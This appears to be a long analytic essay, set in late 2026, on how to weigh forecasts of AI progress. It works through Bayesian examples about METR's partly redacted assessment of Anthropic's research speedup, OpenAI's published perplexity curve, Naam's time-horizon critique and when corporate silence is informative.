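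Other groups have done better on AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also reports that forecasters were about right on benchmarks for 2025, but that they underestimated revenue growth. The two articles seem to describe the same survey, so they count as one piece of evidence. Still, outsiders can evidently predict benchmark results a year ahead without private evidence, at least when they follow the trends closely.

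### How much weight insiders should get

The best argument for giving insiders more weight is that they know different things, which can matter even if they are no more accurate than anyone else. Suppose a group contains nine outsiders, who read the same papers and whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, and one insider whose errors are unrelated to theirs. The nine outsiders count as about 1.2 independent sources. If everyone is equally accurate, the best weighted average gives the insider 45% of the weight, compared with 10% in a simple average. Adding a second insider from the same company, whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first insider's, would raise the insiders' joint share only to 48%.

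If an insider's stake in the company, or the optimism that led him to join it, doubles his average squared error, his weight drops from 45% to 29%. His accuracy, and so the right weight, depends on the question. He may know whether his company has a model with an 8-hour horizon, and then nobody else's opinion should count for much. On AGI in the 2040s, he sees the evidence only a few months early and has no record of being right about such distant dates, so his view can't justify moving a panel's median from 2050 to 2028.

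Panels don't have a good record on distant questions either. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters who were accurate in the short run didn't share a particular view on long-term risks, so short-run accuracy gives no reason to trust a panel's forecast of 2050 over an insider's forecast of 2028, or the reverse. The panel's recent underestimates are a reason to move its dates earlier, but they don't show by how much, because a forecaster can be a year late on a benchmark and still be right about 2050.

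Averaging insiders with a panel can also count the insiders' evidence twice, because panelists read the news. In the LEAP survey on risks, panelists who expected early government restrictions pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. Over the previous nine months, the average expected impact of AI by 2040, on a scale from 1 to 10, had also risen by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. A forecaster who adjusts the panel's latest answers again for the same company news will move too far.

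Forecasts for distant milestones are better kept separate, at least at first. Averaging forecasts of 2028 and 2050 gives 2039, a date that might fit neither view. If insiders give a milestone a 60% chance by 2030 and the panel gives it 10%, a forecaster who puts 30% weight on the insiders' view and 70% on the panel's should say 25%. Keeping the two forecasts separate lets readers see that her answer depends mostly on whom she trusts, and they can replace her weights with their own.

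Keeping the forecasts separate instead of averaging them also lets her learn which group to trust. Suppose insiders give some event next year a 70% chance and the panel gives it 25%. The event is then 2.8 times as likely on the insiders' view as on the panel's, so if it happens, her trust in the insiders' view should rise from 30% to 55%. If it doesn't, her trust should fall to 15%.

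## Verdicts from outsiders who have seen secret evidence

Insiders and forecasting panels can disagree about the pace of AI progress for years, because only the insiders see most of the data. An outside evaluator with access to a company's records can report what they contain, but readers have to decide how far to trust an evaluator who can't show them everything. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best case to study because the company gave METR what it calls unprecedented access to internal data and then removed much of that data from the public version.

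### What METR was allowed to see

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models, and METR used most of them to analyse the data. METR is funded by donations but depends on AI companies for access, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

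thezvi quotes METR's summary of the data. It covered benchmark scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of Anthropic's training methods, computing power, headcount, code, spending on AI agents, and documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model and held about 15 interviews.

Anthropic turned down a small number of METR's requests, and The Indian Express quotes METR as calling its "pipeline of information" "relatively narrow". Two Anthropic researchers did much of the work of collecting and explaining the data. METR believes that nobody at the company knows more than they do about measuring the speedup, but if they had misunderstood something, METR could easily have made the same mistake.

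METR did not ask for or get a chance to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa. This is a significant gap, because testing models is what METR does best. It had to rely on Anthropic's scores without checking how the models handled tasks it chose itself.

### How much faster the models are improving

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and some of the team disagreed with it.

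The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from METR's choices in the analysis, such as which models to include and what distribution of task difficulty to assume.

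The assumption about difficulty matters because benchmark scores have no natural unit. If one model solves 50% of a set of problems, the next solves 60% and a third solves 70%, the two steps are equal only if the newly solved problems were harder than the previous ones by the same amount each time. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well.

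| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period | Time to make what used to be a year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | 7 months |
| METR's main benchmark analysis | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 6 months (4 to 8) |
| The same analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 | 4 to 11 months |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models included | 1.4 | 9 months |
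| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) | 6 months (4 to 9) |

METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models, as Infobae explains. These models also help to distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump, and they made a lasting change look more plausible. If Anthropic made one jump equal to a year of progress and then returned to its old pace, the next twelve months would bring one year of progress at that pace, whereas they would bring two if the pace has doubled for good.

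METR placed unreleased models on the same timeline as the others by using the day each became available to most Anthropic employees. The choice of date can easily distort such a comparison. If an analyst dated old models by public release and new ones by the start of internal use, two months before release, a year of progress would appear to have taken ten months, and the pace would seem 1.2 times as fast even if it hadn't changed.

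The 1.4 for all developers is harder to interpret, and METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.4 is probably closer to the truth. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.9 remains the better estimate for Anthropic.

METR acknowledges that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. If a normal pace would have been 20% faster, the same recent progress would give a ratio of about 1.6 instead of 1.9. AECI also favours tasks with checkable answers, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at open-ended work. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and it thinks AECI has sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects.

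### How much of the speedup comes from AI

A company can speed up by hiring, buying more computing power or having better ideas, so a faster pace doesn't show that AI is responsible. METR is confident that computing power isn't the explanation, because Anthropic had not begun to increase its training compute any faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this very uncertain. It also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

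The interviews help explain the uncertainty. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another said that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on how much AI contributed, so there was no shared view for METR to adopt. The staff's Slack polls don't address this question.

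AI's share of the speedup matters to a forecaster because the possible causes would affect future progress differently. A burst of hiring raises the pace once, and a company can't keep doubling its staff for long. If better models are the main cause, each new one could speed up work on the next. METR therefore sees a significant risk of even faster progress, though it found that AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

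METR also "did not see evidence for significant bottlenecks" that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. ETV Bharat overstated this by reporting that there were no bottlenecks. METR had changed its mind several times as it received more detailed information, and said it might be missing some.

How much "we didn't see one" should count depends on how likely METR was to notice a bottleneck that existed. Suppose a forecaster thinks a serious bottleneck is 50% likely, and that METR would wrongly report one 5% of the time if there were none. If METR would notice a real one 60% of the time, its failure to report one should lower her estimate to 30%. If it would notice a real one only 30% of the time, her estimate should fall only to 42%. METR's changes of mind and its narrow supply of information are reasons to stay closer to 42%.

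### What Anthropic removed

The terms of the assessment allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information from the public report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the removed information. METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions.

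METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR says its descriptions cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But it admits that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing the secret information. As a result, it says, the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

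In November, readers could only decide whether to believe METR, but they could work through most of its reasons in an earlier report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said in that report that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His reasons for them were that the details are commercially sensitive and that revealing exactly what drives the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR is worried about. He called this a tradeoff that the company was still weighing, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

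His second reason is a good one for hiding a training method, which a rival could copy, but it is less convincing for results that reveal no method. METR said the redactions also limited how precisely it could express its estimates of acceleration, and it is harder to see how a more precise estimate would help a competitor. An exact figure might still let a rival infer something about the method, but outsiders can't tell whether a detail was withheld because it was dangerous to reveal or because it was awkward for a company about to sell shares.

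The redactions themselves are weak evidence that Anthropic has found something useful. A company whose staff had only started using the same AI tools as everyone else would have less of a roadmap to hide. The evidence is weak because companies guard ordinary business information too.

### Two versions of the August risk report

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the speedup from AI at less than 2x, while the private version put it at just under 2x. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x.

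METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Nothing in the public wording was false, but saying a number is below a threshold is most misleading when the number is just under it.

This was the opposite of hype from a company preparing to sell shares. But Anthropic also had an incentive to play the speedup down. Its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Ajeya Cotra of METR now thinks the company has crossed it. Anthropic may also have chosen the wording out of caution, since it thought its private estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

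Anthropic's "not yet a factor of 2" and METR's "about twice" could both be right, because they use different baselines. Anthropic's public claim, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes it, compares the company's research with research done without AI, while METR's baseline is a period when staff already used some AI. If the pace has doubled since that period and added help from AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without that help would be 1.2 times the old one, so the help multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If AI was already making research 15% faster in the earlier period, its full contribution is a factor of about 1.9, which is still below 2.

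### How far to move without the evidence

An evaluator can reach the same verdict from strong or weak evidence, so a reader who sees only the verdict has to allow for both. Suppose METR is checking a claim that Anthropic's pace has doubled, and will say "about twice" whether it finds strong or modest evidence. If the claim is true, METR has a 40% chance of finding strong evidence and a 40% chance of finding modest evidence. If the claim is false, those chances are 4% and 20%.

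| What the reader learns | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a 40% prior |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict alone | 3.3 | 69% |
| The verdict, and that the evidence is modest | 2 | 57% |
| The verdict, and that the evidence is strong | 10 | 87% |

The redactions leave readers at 69% when they might otherwise be at 57% or 87%. That is a real loss, but the verdict still justifies a large move from 40%. A reader who refuses to update at all because the evidence is secret is assuming METR would say the same thing whatever it found.

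A good reason not to treat METR that way is its public criticism of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which shows that METR is willing to find fault with a company whose access it needs. McCandlish's remark that many of METR's conclusions match his own is weaker support than it may seem, because he works from the same data and would probably have been more reluctant to endorse conclusions that embarrassed his company.

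thezvi thinks METR is hinting that the case it was allowed to publish is weaker than the one it can't. That may be so, but the secret evidence can't have been decisive. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is also hardly narrower than the 1.1 to 2.9 that came from varying the assumptions in its benchmark analysis. If the hidden evidence had settled the matter, METR should have been able to give a much narrower range.

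For a quantity such as the pace of progress, a forecaster can combine METR's estimate with her own instead of giving a probability to one claim. It makes sense to average the logarithms, since the quantity is a multiplier, and to weight each estimate by one over the square of its uncertainty. Suppose she had expected a pace of 1.2 times the old one, and METR says 2:

- If she considers both estimates equally uncertain, she should move to 1.5.
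- If her own estimate is twice as uncertain as METR's, she should move to 1.8.
- If METR's is twice as uncertain as hers, she should move only to 1.3.

METR's range is wide, so someone with very good reasons to expect 1.2 could reasonably stay close to that figure. Few outsiders had such reasons by November, because Anthropic had already published higher figures.

### Whether the result was already implied

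thezvi, who barely changed his own forecasts, was surprised that the report surprised so many people. He argues that people with the secret information were already "shouting from the rooftops" that it made the situation look grim. Outsiders should have assumed that anyone who saw the data would react this way, so they could have inferred what the data were like without seeing them. METR's staff then saw the data and reacted as the insiders had.

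Part of this argument is weak, because insiders' alarm about danger doesn't measure the pace of progress. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction would be compatible with a speedup factor of 1.3 or 3. Some insiders were probably alarmed before the acceleration began, and others based their fears on public incidents. Hardly anyone could have inferred a factor of 2 from their alarm.

The published figures are better support for thezvi. About six weeks before METR's report, the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5, and the one for Haiku 5.5 then gave 1.7. A reader who had accepted those figures needed to raise her estimate only a little to reach METR's 1.9. That figure isn't separate confirmation, because METR calculated it from Anthropic's own index, with a few more models.

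But some well-informed people had expected less. By thezvi's account, METR's team did not anticipate a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Kwa's July estimate that AI had more than doubled a researcher's output is compatible with a much smaller gain in the company's overall pace. The result was therefore predictable from some of the evidence, but not obvious.

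Readers who changed their forecasts a lot may have moved too far, depending on how likely they thought METR was to reach this verdict even if it were wrong. A reader might give the doubling a 50% chance and think METR would report one 90% of the time if it were real and 60% if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the report should move her only to 60%. If METR had looked and not found a doubling, the ratio would have been 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and she should have fallen to 20%.

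Such a reader learns little from the answer she expected and a lot from an unexpected one. Before the report came out, she gave the finding a 75% chance, the average of 90% and 60%. A finding that someone considers 75% likely can't raise a 50% belief above 67% (0.5/0.75), however reliable the evaluator is. If she had considered it 95% likely, the limit would have been 53%. Anyone who says a report was just what they expected, but changes their belief a lot because of it, has made a mistake.

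Whether the 60% in this example is too high for an evaluator as careful as METR depends on what the pace was if it hadn't doubled. If it was 1.6 times the earlier pace, METR could easily have called it "around twice", and 60% is reasonable. If it was 1.2 times, METR would have been much less likely to say so. With 20% in place of 60%, the likelihood ratio is 4.5, and the reader should move from 50% to 82%.

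Someone who had followed Anthropic's figures was mostly choosing between 1.6 and 2, so a small update was right, but someone who had thought AI hardly helped was choosing between 1.2 and 2, so they were right to make a large one. Both also learned things the earlier figures hadn't covered, such as METR's judgement that the main cause was AI, not training compute.

### What would make such verdicts more useful

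If evaluators registered a forecast before seeing the secret evidence, readers could work out how strong that evidence was. Suppose an evaluator now gives a doubling a 70% chance. If the evaluator started at 20%, the evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 9, and an outsider at 30% should move to 80%. If the evaluator started at 60%, the ratio is only about 1.6, and the outsider should move to 40%. METR apparently started low, which suggests fairly strong evidence, but this is based on thezvi's description of its expectations, not a forecast METR recorded in advance.

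Registration could also help with the redacted material. Anthropic showed METR its forecasts for a future model, and METR could publish a hash of them, which is a short code computed from a document. The code reveals nothing about the contents, but anyone who later sees the document can use the code to check that nobody has altered it. Once the model was public, Anthropic could release the forecasts so readers could check their accuracy. The two organisations could do the same with the full 100-page report and release it when its secrets were no longer worth protecting.

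A second evaluator would catch some of METR's mistakes, and more of them if it did its own investigation. Suppose a positive verdict from one evaluator has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises a reader's confidence from 40% to 73%. If a second evaluator agrees after seeing the same data through the same two Anthropic researchers, its errors might have a correlation of 0.7 with METR's. The pair would then count as 1.2 independent sources, and the reader's confidence should rise only to 77%. If the second evaluator chose its own interviews, requested its own data and tested the models itself, the correlation might be 0.3. The pair would then count as 1.5 sources, and the reader's confidence should rise to 85%.

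An evaluator's right to publish matters most for verdicts that a company would rather keep quiet. Suppose an evaluator reaches a reassuring verdict 80% of the time if a company's research is under control and 30% of the time if it isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.7. If the company can hire five evaluators who make independent errors and publish only a reassuring verdict, it will almost certainly have one to publish if its research is under control, but it will also have one 83% of the time if it isn't, so the ratio falls to 1.2.

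Anthropic has since given METR better terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October the company gave six METR employees access to its internal tools and systems, as part of its pledge to host outside evaluators. METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can describe what was removed and say publicly whether it agrees.

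The November assessment began before this arrangement and was separate from it, so the broader redaction rights still applied. It isn't clear how much more the new terms would have let METR publish. Benchmark scores and staff surveys don't seem to fall into the narrow categories, but a company could stretch "model architecture" to cover much of what makes its research faster.

METR is so far the only evaluator with these terms. UA.News describes two lower levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish their results. A reader who sees a favourable verdict from that level has reason to ask how many other reviews the company commissioned.

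Congress could also obtain the evidence without a company's consent. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that it subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi thinks legislators should read METR's full report. If a committee reviewed the evidence in private, the public would still have to trust someone's summary, but legislators don't depend on Anthropic for data or future access. They would need technical advisers, because even METR's staff found the evidence hard to interpret.

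## When a company publishes its internal measurements

Readers of METR's report had to trust METR about figures they couldn't see. Seventeen days later, on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards in an OpenAI post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. AI companies usually keep such data as trade secrets, as Hindustan Times points out.

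### What perplexity measures

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. Perplexity depends on the probability it gave to the token that came next. The AI company ZeroEntropy explains that a model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were guessing among 10 equally likely options.

If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, the natural logarithms of those probabilities, with the minus signs dropped, are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. Their average, 1.03, is the log-perplexity. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of 2.8, so the model did about as well as someone guessing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

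Pachocki ties OpenAI's scores to abilities that appeared along the way. The second column below assumes that he uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Equally likely options | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | A later, unnamed model | Groundbreaking results on open maths problems |
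| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Future models | Unknown |

Small differences between these scores build up over a long text. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 makes each correct token about 16% more probable on average, so a passage of 100 tokens becomes about 3 million times as probable.

Abilities can also arrive much more suddenly than the scores change. OpenAI had been giving its models open maths problems for over a year when it upgraded to the model that scored 0.76. According to Free Press Journal, answers to long-standing questions then came one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki stresses that it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which scores. A forecaster who extended the curve perfectly would therefore know when a model would reach 0.70, but not what it could do.

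### Three flat years and a steep fall

OpenAI's pretraining scores, where lower is better, barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. thezvi concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning models and the later stages of training. This is good evidence for the anonymous reports of late 2024 that pretraining was yielding less. The scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and were much lower by GPT-6.2. The next internal model scores lower still.

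OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. In a report the company had published four days earlier, its researchers similarly credited people with all the core pretraining ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers had developed ideas in conversation with the coding assistant Codex, and one credited it with key insights.

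METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic may differ, or one of these attributions may be wrong. If OpenAI's attribution is right, its curve is weaker evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own progress than the steepness alone would suggest.

Overall progress at OpenAI doesn't seem to have sped up nearly as sharply. On the company's internal version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives Epoch's own estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, and the two figures cover different periods and probably different models. Better pretraining may have partly replaced gains from reasoning methods instead of adding to them.

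thezvi thinks the perplexity figures should make people more confident that AI progress is accelerating. They should, but the update ought to be large for pretraining and much smaller for AI as a whole.

### What could be wrong with the curve

Mint's *Explained* lists three weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki admits, besides the difficulty of comparing companies' scores. The measure doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It doesn't capture gains from outside pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning, which makes models much more capable without lowering their scores. It's also unknown how low the score can go.

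Log-perplexity can't reach zero because some tokens are unpredictable even for a perfect model, such as a name that a programmer chose on a whim. The lowest possible score is unknown, which makes it hard to say how large an improvement is. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 29% of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.4, and 48% if it is 0.6. As models approach the minimum, the curve will flatten even if each small gain makes them much more capable, so a flat stretch a few years from now would be poor evidence that progress had stalled.

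The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible. OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data (text it kept out of training).

OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o and may not have corrected its figures for the change, which could distort the curve. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 950 tokens instead of 1,000, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91, because the same total error would be averaged over fewer tokens. The switch could therefore hide real progress during the flat years, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

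The choice of test data could explain some of the fall in perplexity in 2026. OpenAI measures perplexity on a fixed snapshot of its own code, so a model trained on more code of that kind would score better without being more capable in general. The mathematical results make it unlikely that this explains the whole fall.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. One model might always rank the right token first but give it a probability of only 51%, for a log-perplexity of 0.67. Another might give the right token a probability of 99% nine times out of ten and 1% the tenth time. It would get a better (lower) score of 0.47, even though its top guess is wrong more often.

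### Naam's case for longer timelines

Published data can also be a reason to expect slower progress. In September, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim came without a success rate for tasks of that length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of 18 November estimated that agents were completing 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

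Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used internal measurements published by OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He estimates that Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes, and OpenAI's on tasks of about 16 minutes. The OpenAI estimate includes his upward adjustment for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks.

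Naam compared these with the 80% time horizons predicted from the models' scores on Epoch's index, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling. The predictions were roughly 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which were 41 and 33 times too long. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

If time horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 corresponds to about 20 months. A forecaster who had been treating benchmark horizons as real ones might move her dates back by that much. But some of the gap comes from how the two sides measure task length. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the relevant field could be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's researchers are experts in their own projects. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gap would be a factor of 3.3, or about seven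 months.

Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real ones. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of the differences. A computer can score every METR task, none involves working with other agents, and few punish mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Research at AI companies involves all the difficulties that these tasks leave out, so the companies' agents ought to do worse there than the benchmarks predict.

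Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's success rates suggest that this claim depends heavily on the choice of an 80% threshold. From March to October, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

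A rough calculation can turn these rates into time horizons if we treat the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long and assume that each doubling of length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount. In October, the log-odds fell from −0.16 at 2.8 hours to −0.62 at 5.7 hours, which is about one doubling. Starting from 2.8 hours, task length would have to fall by about a third of a halving to reach 50% success (log-odds of 0) and by more than three halvings to reach 80% (log-odds of 1.39).

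| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which isn't much slower than the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% figures lie far outside the range of two to eight hours, so the match with Naam's 16 minutes may be luck. But agents could well have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. The 80% horizon matters more for forecasting when AI will work unsupervised, and the 50% horizon for forecasting how much it will help people who check its work.

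OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may also come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. The agents improved less than the success rates imply if researchers picked easier tasks, and more if they responded to better agents by handing over harder work.

Success rates also varied widely between kinds of work, which a single average doesn't show. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions, but at only 29% of tasks involving building environments for training or testing models and 25% of those involving code that runs finished models.

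Agents can be useful even if their reliable horizon is short. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. The company also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Nobody had to make the trade, so these answers are no more reliable than other staff polls. Still, agents that often fail can speed up research if people notice the failures quickly. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is therefore compatible with Naam's numbers.

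Naam's figures are a good reason to push back forecasts of when AI will do research unsupervised, though probably by less than 20 months. They are a much weaker reason to expect slower progress while people still check the AI's work.

### What silence reveals

Naam says he used little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published anything as detailed as OpenAI has. thezvi has called on Anthropic, Google and other developers to publish their perplexity scores too. Readers may be tempted to conclude that a company that doesn't publish such data has something to hide.

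The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out in 1981 when this inference is sound. Suppose each company has a quality between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and can withhold its figure but not lie about it. Each company wants outsiders to think its quality is as high as possible. If all of them stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average, 0.5, so any company above 0.5 would do better by publishing. Outsiders would then realise that the silent companies averaged only 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too. This continues until every company except the worst has a reason to publish.

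The argument breaks down if publishing is costly. Say it costs 0.2, perhaps because rivals learn from the figure, and call the dividing line *c*. Silent companies lie between 0 and c, so outsiders assume they average c/2. A company exactly at the line must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent:

c − 0.2 = c/2

This gives c = 0.4. Companies above 0.4 publish, and outsiders assume an average of 0.2 for the rest. Other costs give different results:

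| Cost of publishing | Who publishes | Average quality of silent companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Practically everyone | 0 |
| 0.1 | Companies above 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | Companies above 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | Companies above 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 or more | Nobody | 0.5 |

Silence is strong evidence of poor figures when publishing costs little, but it is no evidence once the cost reaches 0.5. The cost may also differ between companies. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggests that OpenAI also wanted to stay in the news and set a standard for its competitors to follow. A company that published second would get less of both benefits, so it might stay silent even if its figures were equally good.

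### Whether Anthropic's silence means anything

The theory also assumes that everyone knows which news is good, and for Anthropic this isn't clear. A steep fall in perplexity would please investors, but it would worry people who fear AI is advancing too fast, and it might encourage the government to step in. A flat curve would have the opposite effects.

The same model can include this uncertainty. Suppose the cost is still 0.2, but the company is equally likely to want to look advanced or slow. A company that wants to look advanced now publishes only if its figure is above 0.7, and one that wants to look slow only if its figure is below 0.3. The silent companies that want to look advanced have an average figure of 0.35, and those that want to look slow average 0.65. The two groups are the same size, so outsiders who see silence should assume an average of 0.5, as they did before.

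There are also more ordinary explanations. Anthropic has said it prefers to evaluate capabilities directly, although thezvi complains it hasn't named a concrete alternative to perplexity. Anthropic also had only eight days to respond before thezvi made his appeal. The difficulty of comparing scores between companies is a weaker excuse, because he mainly wants to see how they change within one company's family of models.

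Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom thezvi quotes, strongly suspects that the unredacted METR report contains equivalent scores for Anthropic's models, though he has no inside information. If he is right, Anthropic has the scores and chose to withhold them, possibly for the reason it gave for the METR redactions, that the details could help rivals go faster.

All this makes the likelihood ratio very close to 1. Suppose there was a 90% chance that Anthropic would have stayed silent so far if its pretraining were ahead of OpenAI's, and a 95% chance if it were behind. Someone who gave Anthropic a 50% chance of being ahead should then lower that to about 49%.

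Silence from OpenAI would be more informative, because the company has already shown that it will accept the drawbacks of publishing. Suppose there were a 90% chance that it would release another update if its trends continued, but only a 50% chance if they had broken. A missing update would then be five times as likely after a break, and a forecaster who had put the chance of a break at 20% should raise it to 56%. She still wouldn't know whether progress had stalled or had become fast enough to alarm the company.

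## How these signals enter release and pause decisions

OpenAI published its perplexity figures partly to help AI companies agree on when to hold back. A forecaster only needs a good estimate of what will happen, but someone deciding whether to release a model or start training the next one also has to weigh the harm it could do against what would be lost by waiting.

### When a report should change a decision

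A simple rule is to hold a model back if

probability of harm × loss that waiting averts > cost of waiting.

If the loss from harm is 20 times the cost of waiting, the company should wait whenever the probability of harm is above 1/20, or 5%. Suppose its managers put the probability at 3%, then receive a report that the model is hard to control. If the report has a likelihood ratio of 2, the probability rises to about 6%, so they should now hold the model back. If they had started at 30%, the same report would have raised the probability to 46%, a much bigger change, but it would not have affected the decision because they should already have been waiting.

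At 30%, only reassuring evidence could change the decision, and it would have to be strong, such as a test result about eight times as probable from a safe model as from a dangerous one. At 3%, the strength of the warning that managers need depends on how large the loss is:

| Loss averted, as a multiple of the cost of waiting | Threshold for waiting | Likelihood ratio needed to reach it from 3% |
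|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 32 |
| 5 | 20% | 8 |
| 20 | 5% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 1% | None, since 3% is already above it |

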